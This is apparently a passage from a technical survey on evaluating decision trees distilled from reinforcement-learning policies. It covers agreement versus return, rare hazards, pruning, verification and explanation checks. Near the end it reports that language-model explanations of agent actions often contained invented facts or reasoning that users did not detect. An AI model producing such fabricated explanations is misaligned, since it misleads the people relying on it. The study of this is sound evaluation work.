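The measure that classed steering as left, straight or right accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in driving scores (0.22²), and the best measure accounted for about 48 per cent. Three steering categories do not record whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, and the driving score depends heavily on such decisions, so the low figure does not show that action agreement is useless in general.

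The best metric gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, Aich and colleagues ran each network several times with different units randomly switched off (dropout) and measured how much its predictions varied. Using a group of separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. This fits the idea that errors in unusual or difficult situations do more harm than errors on an empty road, though Aich and colleagues did not measure the effect of each error.

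If the 82 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79. The true interval is wider because many of the models were versions of the same network, saved at different stages or with different amounts of dropout. Deliberately damaging networks with dropout also added models that drove very badly to the sample, which tends to raise a correlation. Codevilla and colleagues left out the worse half of their models, which tends to lower it, so the correlations from the two studies are not directly comparable.

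Aich and colleagues also tested small robot vehicles. On short courses with a traffic light and crossing toys, the uncertainty-weighted error again had the highest correlations. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better. None of these studies tested the method on distilled trees. A single tree has no units to switch off, but an evaluator could fit several trees to different samples of the teacher's episodes and give more weight to states where the trees disagree.

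### Telling the explanations apart

None of the experiments with distilled surrogates reports agreement separately for the teacher's states and the surrogate's states, so they can't show how much of a gap in return comes from drift. The Lunar Lander surrogates in *ReShap* would make a good test case. If the tree's agreement with the DQN teacher fell from 78 per cent on states the teacher visits to 40 per cent on states the tree visits, drift would be the likely cause of the tree's poor return.

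If agreement stayed near 78 per cent, an evaluator could use the simulator to measure the return lost at a sample of the disagreements. A few large losses would suggest that some disagreements are serious errors. The same test on logistic regression would show where its choices led to a higher return than the teacher's.

The evaluator should repeat both tests with several teachers, including some that land reliably. A surrogate can easily disagree with a weak teacher and still earn a higher return, so results from weak teachers alone would exaggerate how often agreement and return conflict. Using surrogates of the same size would also make the comparison fairer, because a larger tree can improve both measures.

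## Divergence in rare and safety-relevant states

Action agreement and average return both weight a situation by how often it arises. A surrogate can therefore fail every time in some rare situation and still score almost perfectly on both.

### A hazard in one episode in 1,000

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 500 steps. It earns 500 points for finishing a trip and nothing if it crashes. On one trip in 1,000, a cyclist cuts across its path for five steps. The teacher always brakes in time. The surrogate copies the teacher everywhere else but never brakes for the cyclist, so it crashes on every such trip.

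| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's average return | 0.999 × 500 | 499.5, or 0.1% below the teacher |
| Agreement on the teacher's states | 1 − (1/1,000) × (5/500) | 99.999% |
| Chance that 100 test episodes contain no cyclist | 0.999^100 | 90% |
| Episodes needed for a 95% chance of at least one cyclist | ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 | About 3,000 |

If the 100 test episodes contain no cyclist, both policies earn 500 points every time, and the surrogate passes an equivalence test with any margin. Running more episodes doesn't fix this if the evaluator looks only at the average, because the true difference is half a point and, with enough episodes, the surrogate would pass a test with a margin of one point. So the evaluator has to count crashes separately.

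Even after n independent episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The pole-balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* lasted the full 1,000 steps in all 50 validation episodes, which is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more episodes than seeing one failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy that controls the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, one failure takes roughly 2,800 simulated runs on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000. Fifty trials on a real robot would have less than a 2 per cent chance of showing any failure.

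### Why fitting a small tree removes rare decisions

The braking rule may be missing because the training data contain no cyclist. Dahlin and colleagues recorded 750 teacher episodes for Cart Pole, and a training set of the same size here would have a 47 per cent chance of containing no cyclist.

Even when the data include the hazard, the fitting procedure gives it little weight. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a widely used software library, scores each possible split by

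G = (n_left / n) · H_left + (n_right / n) · H_right

where n is the number of training pairs at the node, n_left and n_right are the numbers sent each way, and H is the impurity of each group. CART picks the split with the lowest G, so a group's influence depends on its size.

Suppose 1,000 teacher episodes yield 500,000 state-action pairs, five of which show the robot braking for a cyclist. Separating those five from the pairs where the teacher keeps driving lowers the Gini impurity of the whole data set by at most 0.00002. Separating 5,000 pairs that are evenly divided between left and right turns lowers it by 0.005, 250 times as much. A tree with a limited number of leaves will usually use them to separate the turns.

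A minimum leaf size can prevent the tree from learning the braking rule. The scikit-learn documentation suggests trying five samples per leaf first, but with a minimum of six, no leaf could contain only the five braking states.

Pruning removes rare rules as well. Cost-complexity pruning minimises

R(T) + α · (number of leaves)

where R(T) is the tree's total impurity, weighted by the number of samples in each leaf, and α is a fixed charge per leaf. Merging the braking leaf with its neighbour raises R(T) by at most 0.00002 and saves α, so any α above 0.00002 removes the rule.

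Reduced error pruning instead tests each branch on data the tree was not fitted to. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) points out that this method always prunes a branch that receives no pruning examples. If the pruning data come from 100 episodes, the braking branch has a 90 per cent chance of receiving none.

Ringer and Tokic developed a pruning method that runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the least-visited nodes first. They acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, and rely on the average-return check described earlier to protect them. That check would not protect the braking rule, because removing the rule lowers the average return by only half a point, and doesn't change it in a benchmark without a cyclist.

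Pruning and size limits cause these losses, which are not inherent to decision trees. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) discusses evidence that trees grown until every leaf holds a single label overestimate how common the rarer label is. A tree grown that far could keep the braking rule, but it would usually be too large to read.

Training weights such as VIPER's make states count for more when a wrong action there does more harm, provided the recordings include those states. Giving every action equal total weight, which the scikit-learn documentation recommends when one label dominates, helps less reliably. If the teacher also brakes at every junction, braking is common, and the five cyclist states remain a tiny share of the braking examples.

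### Rare states and critical states

A rare state need not be critical, and a critical state need not be rare. The delivery robot could meet all four combinations.

| | Choice matters little | Choice matters greatly |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Driving along an empty path | Stopping at the kerb of a busy road |
| Rare | Passing a fallen branch beside the path | A cyclist cutting across |

Cost-weighted agreement would reveal a surrogate that fails to stop at kerbs, because ordinary test episodes contain many of them. It would reveal a failure to brake for a cyclist only if the test set included one.

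Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − average_a Q(s, a) > t

for a chosen threshold t. The left side is the loss from acting at random instead of choosing the best action. If braking is worth 500 points and the four other actions nothing, it equals 400. If four actions are worth 500 and one is worth nothing, it equals only 100, although VIPER would give both states the same weight of 500. A high threshold can therefore leave out states where just one action is disastrous.

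For policies that output probabilities, Huang and colleagues also use low entropy of the action distribution, which means the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. They found Q-values more reliable in practice.

Both methods use the policy's own estimates to decide which states are critical. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical. If the teacher has that fault, a list of critical states drawn from its Q-values will omit red lights, and the evaluator won't test the surrogate there. People who know the task should therefore add hazards to the list.

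### Harms the reward leaves out

Suppose the robot's reward counts only completed deliveries, and the surrogate passes much closer to pedestrians than the teacher does. If both complete the same number of deliveries on average, the expected difference in return is zero. Running more episodes would estimate this difference more precisely but would not reveal the close passes.

An incomplete reward can even make a harmful policy look better. *MC-CPO* (2026) studies a simulated tutoring system whose return measures student engagement. A policy trained without constraints earned a return of 0.999, close to the maximum, but violated the teaching constraints in nearly every episode. A policy trained to respect them earned 0.600. A surrogate of the constrained policy would therefore earn a higher return if it behaved more like the unconstrained one.

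The remedy is to record harm separately from return for both policies. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), networks learn from the recorded training histories of other agents. More histories from the better expert generally raised the return. But on two simulated robots, a network trained only on those histories had a higher safety cost and exceeded its safety budget more often than one trained on 75 per cent of them.

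Total reward can obscure harmful events even when the reward function penalises them. Dmitruka and Freivalds penalised overloads in the reward for their power-grid controllers. In one test scenario, the distilled tree completed the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. The simulator permits short overloads, so this did not count as a failure. Reporting the highest line loading in each episode would reveal such events.

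Two policies with similar failure rates can also fail in different scenarios. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), a large driving policy failed in 5.2 per cent of scenarios in the CARLA simulator, and a network distilled from it failed in 5.0 per cent. Their outcomes could differ in as few as 0.2 per cent of scenarios, if the distilled network fails only where the large policy does, or as many as 10.2 per cent, if the two never fail in the same scenario. An evaluator who runs both policies on the same scenarios can count how often only the surrogate fails.

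### Testing in hazardous states

A simple improvement is to report agreement separately for hazardous states. In the cyclist example, agreement would be 0 per cent for states with a cyclist and 100 per cent for the rest. Separate reporting requires a rule for recognising hazards and enough recorded examples of them, and five consecutive states from one encounter are far too few for a reliable percentage.

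If the simulator can start from any state, the evaluator can collect more examples of a hazard by starting episodes just before it. Suppose the surrogate crashes in a tenth of cyclist encounters. Starting 29 episodes with a cyclist gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. Ordinary testing would need about 30,000 episodes for the same chance.

The starting states have to be survivable, because we learn nothing about the surrogate from a state where every policy crashes. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several policies to select varied starting states that are difficult but known to be solvable. In a distillation test, a starting state is known to be solvable if the teacher succeeds from it.

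*Importance sampling* converts the results of such a test back into a natural failure rate. The estimate over N episodes is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ W_i · 1{episode i fails}

where W_i is the natural probability of episode i's starting conditions divided by their probability in the test. Suppose half the test episodes start with a cyclist and the other half follow the natural mix. Each cyclist episode then has a weight of about 0.002. If 50 of 100 episodes end in a crash, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.1 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary testing would need about 100,000 episodes for the same precision.

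*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also mixes natural and targeted starting states, and derives a guaranteed limit on the failure probability. Including natural starting states keeps the importance weights bounded, and in the cyclist test no weight can exceed 2.

This method is efficient only for hazards the evaluator has thought of. If the surrogate also crashes on black ice but the evaluator didn't list ice as a hazard, ice appears only in the natural half of the test. These crashes are then harder to find than in an ordinary test with the same number of episodes.

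### Searching for disagreements

An automatic search can find hazards that nobody listed. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, compare two agents in a loop:

1. Choose a starting state from a collection and alter it slightly.
2. Run both agents from the altered state.
3. Report the state if the comparison agent earns more than the tested agent by a set margin.
4. Keep the state for further alteration if it led to unfamiliar situations or seems likely to expose a weakness.

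The comparison agent is a challenger trained on records of the tested agent's behaviour. For a distilled policy, the teacher could take that role. Across five simulated tasks, the search found an average of 2,518 cases per task in which the challenger did better than the tested agent. This number includes trivial gaps because the margin for counting a case was zero.

The method assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic. If either is random, one agent may do better by chance, so the evaluator would have to repeat each comparison. The search also compares rewards, so it would miss the close passes to pedestrians unless the evaluator compared a measure of harm instead.

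*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for starting positions that reveal a policy's behavior. The algorithm encodes the positions as strings of bits, flips bits and recombines strings, and keeps the positions that produce the most varied set of paths and levels of certainty. This method examines one policy at a time. To compare a surrogate with its teacher, an evaluator could instead keep the starting positions from which their two paths end furthest apart.

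Random alterations may rarely produce a failure that requires several unlikely events together. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a generative model of the system's inputs and resulting behaviour, and shifts its samples towards those with a high danger score. The paper proves that this raises the chance of drawing a failure exactly when failures score higher than non-failures, so a poorly chosen score can make the search less likely to find them.

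After finding a state where the two policies choose different actions, the evaluator still has to compare the consequences. Like Amitai and Amir's method, *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) runs both policies briefly from that state. The evaluator can check the final states for harm even if the rewards are equal, although a short run may end before the harm occurs.

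*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) uses recordings to train a detector that picks out the states that best distinguish two policies. In a test with two policies that both earned high returns, the detector gave its highest scores to states inside a forbidden room. The detector can only find differences that appear in the recordings.

None of these searches can rule out dangerous disagreements. The number of cases found depends on which states were searched, so it is not an estimate of how often the surrogate fails in use.

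### Comparing estimates of risk

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, separate danger from task performance by training two estimators for a policy. Q_task(s, a) predicts future reward. Q_risk(s, a) predicts the future cost of safety violations if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … ]

where c_t is the safety cost t steps later and γ is a discount factor. A state is safety-critical if the policy chooses an action there whose Q_risk exceeds a threshold.

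xSRL explains a policy with a graph, not a distilled tree. Each node groups similar states, and each edge shows an action and how often it leads to another group. Shefin and colleagues measured separately how well the graph predicted actions, risk and task reward. The table shows three agents that steer towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. The errors are normalised root mean square errors, so lower is better.

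| Agent | Actions predicted | Risk error | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Separate safety policy (AdvExRL) | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Task and safety trained together (SQRL) | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The graph predicted the actions of the last two agents about equally well, but its risk error was nearly twice as large for SQRL as for the other agent. SQRL also had the smallest task error of the five agents tested, so neither action agreement nor reward accuracy would have shown how poorly the graph represented SQRL's risk.

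For a distilled tree, an evaluator can train Q_risk for the teacher and calculate the extra risk of each disagreement:

Q_risk(s, π_S(s)) − Q_risk(s, π_T(s))

This is the earlier formula with harm in place of reward. Without discounting, its average sum over the states the surrogate visits in an episode equals the average extra harm per episode. The calculation requires a recorded measure of harm. The estimator also needs training examples of the hazard, since its predictions near a cyclist are unreliable if the training data contain no cyclists.

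Shefin and colleagues also used the risk estimates to choose high-risk states in which to force a policy to take harmful actions. An attack rate of 50 per cent reduced the agent's safety by about 72 per cent. Applying the same disturbances to a teacher and its surrogate would show whether the surrogate recovers less often. However, an agent may seldom meet such conditions in normal use.

### A losing case for a perfect Pong player

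Formal verification covers every state in a specified set, however rare. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off the walls and a paddle guards the bottom of the screen. Their network and the 31-node tree they distilled from it with VIPER both earned the maximum of 250 points in each of 50 test games.

They then wrote the ball's motion, the paddle and the tree's rules as conditions for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. They used it to search for a ball that started in the upper half of the screen and did not return there within 40 steps. If no such ball existed, every ball that started there would keep returning and the tree could never lose.

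Z3 found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs:

- They added a rule at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly.
- They left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units.

Z3 found no losing case after either repair, and each check took less than five seconds. One repair lengthened the paddle but left the tree unchanged, so the tree can still lose with the original paddle.

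The network did not lose in the case Z3 found, so this was a real divergence that had not appeared in 50 perfect games. But Bastani and colleagues note that the network might have other losing cases. The proof for the repaired tree does not rule them out.

Such a proof requires a model of the task and holds only under its assumptions. The Pong proof, for instance, assumes that the ball's vertical speed is at least one unit per step. The group could not verify a tree for Atari Pong this way because they had no model of the game's dynamics. For Cart Pole, they used a linear approximation of the physics and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

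### Verifying distilled trees for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applies verification to a harder task, in which several simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. A separate tree imitates each drone's network. The trees matched the networks' actions in 98.2 per cent of held-out examples for teams of three drones, 97.9 per cent for teams of five and 96.8 per cent for teams of seven. Trees given only the raw observations, without hand-designed variables such as the distance to the nearest target, reached 78.2 per cent agreement.

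The study checked 18 properties with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process. Five properties concerned safety, six progress towards the targets and seven cooperation. The trees met 16, including all five for safety. They failed the other two, which concerned reaching all three targets and dividing roles among the drones. The table compares some of these results with those from 10,000 simulated episodes of the original networks.

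| Event | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target reached | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets reached | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

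The calculated probabilities are estimates, not strict guarantees about the trees. PRISM analysed a model that occasionally replaced each leaf's action with a random one, to reflect the mixture of labels in that leaf, and represented neighbouring drones by movement statistics from 1,000 episodes. According to the study, this does not produce provably conservative limits.

Trees can also meet a probability requirement despite rare hazards. If an unusual arrangement occurred in one episode in 1,000 and always made the tree-controlled drones collide, it would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the collision rate, and the trees would still pass. The results apply only to drones that start at random positions, so they do not cover a team launched from one corner.

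One reason given in the study for the similar safety results is that only 7 per cent of the disagreements between trees and networks happened when a drone was within two cells of another. This does not show that agreement was high in those states. The trees and networks disagreed on 2.1 per cent of all examples, so disagreements near another drone made up 0.021 × 0.07, or about 0.15 per cent, of all examples. Calculating the disagreement rate in close encounters also requires the share of examples in which drones were that close. If that share was 5 per cent, the policies disagreed in about 3 per cent of close encounters, but if it was 0.5 per cent, they disagreed in about 29 per cent.

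### What would carry a proof over to the network

The study gives a formula for transferring a safety result from a tree to its network:

p_T ≤ p_S + Hε

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities of the harmful event under the teacher and the surrogate, and ε is the disagreement rate. With p_S = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the limit is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the formula says nothing about the network, as the study itself points out. With five drones the limit is weaker still, because a disagreement by any one of them can change what happens to the whole team.

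The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulation, where the collision rate of about 0.2 per cent does not depend on the trees. The simulation could miss a hazard that appears in fewer than one episode in several thousand.

A proof about the surrogate also holds for the network if the network chooses the same action as the surrogate in every state the surrogate can reach from the permitted starts. Given the same start and the same random events, the two policies then never diverge. Agreement on a sample of states can't establish this condition, however high it is. In a small task, such as Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door grid world, a computer can compare the policies in every reachable state. This is harder for the drones' networks because they have memory, so their actions can depend on earlier observations as well as the current state.

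A weaker condition is enough if the evaluator proves more about the task. For each leaf of the tree, the evaluator lists a set of allowed actions and proves two statements:

- The network always chooses an allowed action in the states that leaf covers.
- The system stays safe whichever allowed actions a policy chooses.

In toy Pong, the list could permit any movement while the ball is far away and only movements towards the ball when it is close. The network could then often disagree with the tree without affecting the proof. For continuous actions, the network's action must always stay within a distance e of the tree's, and the tree must remain safe when any error up to e is added to its action.

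Proving the first statement still requires proving something about a neural network. This is easier than a proof about a whole episode because it covers one decision at a time, but it can still be slow, as the solver times given earlier for a Pong network show.

An evaluator who accepts a statistical guarantee can use φ, the share of the network's episodes that contain at least one disagreement:

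p_T ≤ p_S + φ

Let φ be the share of episodes in which any drone's tree disagrees with its policy. If the trees' true collision rate is 0.3 per cent, φ must be below 0.7 per cent to show that the drones' collision rate is below 1 per cent. About 430 episodes without a disagreement would establish that with 95 per cent confidence. The existing trees disagree far too often for this. If each drone's tree disagrees in 2.1 per cent of steps, independently from step to step, even one drone would complete 200 steps without a disagreement in only about 1.4 per cent of episodes.

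Alternatively, the study proposes replacing each estimated action probability with a range. By its estimate, this would raise the calculated collision limit from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, still within the requirement. The result would apply to the networks only if the ranges contained the networks' action probabilities in every situation the model distinguishes, and if those situations captured everything that affects the networks' actions. Rare situations would again be the hardest to cover, because a range estimated from a handful of visits is very wide.

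## Choosing the measure by what the surrogate is for

Researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks long before deep reinforcement learning, and they also had to decide what made a good copy. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria that became the standard:

- *Fidelity* is the share of test examples on which the rules give the same answer as the network.
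- *Accuracy* is the share on which the rules give the correct answer.
- *Consistency* means that rules extracted in different training sessions give the same answers.
- *Comprehensibility* depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that the first two can conflict. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Rules that copy all its answers have 100 per cent fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. Rules that correct its ten errors have 100 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent fidelity. On each of those ten images, the rules can match the network or the right answer, but not both, so

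fidelity + accuracy ≤ 1 + the network's accuracy

Rules that score 80 per cent on both measures total 1.6, well below the limit of 1.9 here, and can improve on both by fixing mistakes on images the network gets right. The conflict becomes unavoidable only when the rules are close to the limit.

An algorithm that Zhou and colleagues published in 2003 produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting, and the reverse under another. Zhou concluded that fidelity is irrelevant if the rules will do the network's job, and that accuracy is irrelevant if they are meant to show how the network works. In the second case, he considered rules more accurate than the network undesirable because they do not show what it does. He held that consistency and comprehensibility matter in both cases.

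### Building a controller or studying one

Reinforcement learning has no list of correct actions, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected return. He divides research on surrogates into two directions. In the first, researchers want a readable controller, and they use the network only to help train the surrogate and can discard it once the surrogate performs well enough. In the second, the network stays in control and researchers use the surrogate to study it. Bewley argues that researchers should commit to one direction, judging the surrogate by return in the first and by some form of agreement with the network in the second.

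Zhou's conflict differs for agents because an optimal policy can have equally good alternatives, whereas any rule that disagrees with an always-correct classifier is wrong. In the two-route maze, the surrogate disagrees with the teacher without losing any return. Training for return alone can therefore lead a surrogate away from its teacher even where the teacher makes no mistakes.

The usefulness of the power-grid tree distilled by Dmitruka and Freivalds depends on its purpose, because it controlled the grid better than its teacher network in testing but could mislead as an explanation of that network. The tree reached the three-week limit in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network, so an engineer who used it to predict when the network fails would expect too few failures. An engineer who read the tree's rules would also conclude that busbar connections drive the network's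 decisions, although the network relied mainly on line loadings, according to a ranking of its inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds caution that this ranking method is less reliable when the inputs are correlated. They also note that engineers think about switching in terms of connections, so the tree may be easier to audit than the network.

When a tree is used for verification, the right measure depends on whether the network or the tree will act. Bewley criticises Bastani and colleagues for training a tree on the states it reaches itself and then using it to prove properties of the network, which visits different states. The criticism is sound if the network stays in control, but if the tree acts instead, a proof about the tree does not depend on the network. Verification also allows larger trees, because a solver can handle trees that are far too large for a person to read, such as the drone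 trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. For human auditors, the paper suggests extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

### When the copy outperforms the original

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested the warning about surrogates that outperform their originals on networks that predict numbers. He trained a network to predict house prices on data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. He measured fidelity by R², as defined earlier for continuous actions. The errors below are root mean square errors against the actual prices.

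| Homes tested | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest-income group, the network's error rose sharply and the surrogate became the better predictor, while fidelity stayed about the same as in the middle group. Someone who judged the network by the surrogate's error there would have underestimated the network's error. R² also depends on how much the network's own predictions vary, so similar fidelity does not mean that the surrogate's predictions were equally close to the network's in both groups. The experiment involved single predictions, so errors could not compound.

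A second experiment shows that a surrogate with high fidelity can still be a poor replacement. A linear surrogate of a network that predicted medical insurance costs had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear formula fitted directly to the data did better than the surrogate, with an R² of 0.78. An evaluation of a tree meant to replace a policy should therefore, where possible, compare it with a tree of the same size trained directly for return.

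### The case for reporting both

*ReShap* treats return as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic, because in Lunar Lander the surrogate with lower agreement earned a far higher return. This order makes sense for a surrogate that will act, but the paper also aims to help people understand and trust the original network. Its study of 50 participants tested only whether they could follow a decision tree. They worked out the tree's action in selected Ms. Pac-Man states, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so a good score does not show that people can predict the network. The researchers chose this tree partly because it outperformed the network, and Bewley's argument implies that this is a drawback in an explanation.

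Other studies, such as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, also report both measures. Bewley considers it a mistake to judge a surrogate by its return if it was trained for agreement, but that seems too strict as a rule for publication. One set of recorded episodes can supply both figures, and readers may want the surrogate for a different purpose than its makers did. Agreement can also help explain a poor return. The danger is choosing the deciding measure after seeing the results, so evaluators should name it beforehand.

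### Explaining whole episodes

Some explanations require running the surrogate, as when a person wants to know whether a robot will reach its destination rather than which way it will turn next. The surrogate's return then serves as a forecast of the teacher's return from the same starting state. A forecast that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low, so the evaluator should measure fidelity by comparing the two returns from each starting state.

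Bewley allows explanatory models that predict something other than the next action. In *TripleTree*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) built a tree that groups states by the agent's action, the expected return and the way the state changes over time. The surrogate in *DreamTest* only has to rank situations by how likely the agent is to fail, not predict exactly when it will fail.

Running an explanation as a controller can also overstate how well it reproduces the policy. In the grid world that Mern and colleagues used, the original policy took over once the tree ended. The trees' shortfall shrank as the number of available actions grew, and the researchers suggest this was because the trees were shallower, so the original policy took over sooner. A tree that covered only the first step could score almost perfectly on this test even though it explained almost nothing. The evaluator should therefore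 report how many steps the tree controlled.

### Keeping behaviour that someone has approved

Bewley's rule that a replacement should be judged by its return fails when the original's decisions have already been approved. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in large tables computed in advance. The advice is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up several gigabytes, too much for typical onboard computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to replace them. Here the tables are the original and the networks are the copies, but choosing a measure raises the same questions.

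*Reluplex* (2017) notes that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously. But the certification covers the table's decisions, so any change, even an improvement, needs new evidence. The paper adds that simulating 1.5 million encounters, which was part of an earlier certification method, cannot prove that a network has no faulty behaviour.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five such networks with the tables. Agreement was 92 to 99 per cent in states where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent where the advice was to turn. An overall percentage would mostly reflect the first group, which covers much more of the state space.

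Zhou's conflict disappears in this case. If the table's answer is correct by definition, fidelity and accuracy are the same number. The required agreement is 100 per cent, and there are two ways to reach it:

- Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, store every table entry that the network gets wrong in a smaller table, which the system consults first. In their best designs the network handled at least 97 per cent of entries. The check covers only the points listed in the table, so it does not establish how the network behaves between them.
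- Boniol and colleagues convert the tables into decision diagrams, which resemble trees but store each repeated subtree only once. The diagram for one table has 483,638 nodes. Nobody could read it, but it reproduces every decision.

A small distilled tree will rarely match an approved network exactly, so it needs two kinds of test. Measuring agreement shows how much of the network's behaviour the tree has kept, and measuring return and harm shows whether the changes are acceptable.

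### Explaining only when the tree agrees

A surrogate can also explain individual decisions, with a check before each explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, studied a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid of 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The agents either explored every room first, dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, or moved in a fixed pattern. The researchers distilled each agent into a decision tree. To explain an action, they gave a large language model the tests on the tree's path to that action and asked it to describe the reason in plain language.

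Over 5,000 episodes, the trees matched between 83 and 100 per cent of the agents' actions. The match was lowest for the exploring engineer and highest for agents with the fixed pattern. The system produces an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept this check in a later version, described in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*.

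The check prevents the system from explaining an action the agent did not take, but it does not establish that the reason given is right. An engineer may move east under either the exploring or the rubble-clearing strategy, with the two differing only at the next step. A tree that represents the wrong strategy would pass the check and give the wrong reason for the move. An earlier paper on the method, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), acknowledges that the rules on the path are only ones the agent may have used.

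Checking whether an explanation predicts the agent's later actions is a partial test of it. In most groups of cases in the 2023 study, the language model used its own explanation to predict the agent's next action correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. This fell to 40 per cent when a rubble-clearing agent was about to complete its current goal, because the tree path held little information about what came next. Each figure is based on only 20 cases. A wrong explanation can also accompany correct predictions. When the model was given sample actions instead of a tree path, it predicted at least 60 per cent of the fixed-pattern agents' next actions but never identified why the agents took them.

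Readers may not notice such errors. About half of the explanations written from sample actions contained invented facts or reasoning, yet the 40 participants in the preference study liked them no less than the others. The 2025 study used a better test of understanding: it asked people to predict the agent's next action, and they did so more accurately with the tree-based explanations.

The check also leaves about 17 per cent of the exploring engineer's actions without an explanation, and these may include the unusual decisions that people most want explained. An evaluator should report that share and describe the states involved. To test the reasons given, the evaluator can change a fact the explanation cites and query the agent again. If the engineer supposedly went east because of rubble in a room, it should often choose differently once the rubble is gone. Users of the 2023 system could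 ask such what-if questions, but the language model rather than the agent answered them.

### One tree, three reports

This invented example applies three sets of requirements to one tree. A network steers a warehouse robot on trips of up to 500 steps. A trip earns 500 points if the robot arrives without a collision and zero otherwise. The evaluator runs the network and its distilled tree on 2,000 new trips with the same starts and random events. The network fails on 40 trips and the tree on 32, so their average returns are 490 and 492. Another 500 trips begin with a person close to the robot. A solver has proved that the tree always slows down or stops when a person is within two metres.

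| Use | Measure | Tested on | Requirement, set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Tree's return minus network's, 90% interval | 2,000 paired trips | Lower end above −5 | 0 to +4, pass |
| Replace | Tree's collision rate minus network's, 90% interval | 500 paired trips starting near a person | Upper end below 1 percentage point | −1.2 to +0.8, pass |
| Explain | Action agreement, 95% interval | All states the network visits | Lower end at least 95% | 95.4% to 96.6%, pass |
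| Explain | Action agreement, 95% interval | The network's states near a person | Lower end at least 95% | 87% to 89%, fail |
| Explain | Network's failed trips on which the tree also fails | The same starts | At least 90% | 24 of 40 (60%), fail |
| Verify the network | Network's actions other than slowing or stopping | The network's states within two metres of a person | None | 300 of 100,000, fail |

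The tree passes as a replacement. The 5-point margin allows one extra failed trip in 100, and there is no upper limit because a higher return is welcome. The tree would have failed if either interval had crossed its margin. The evaluator would still publish the agreement figures but would not use them in the decision.

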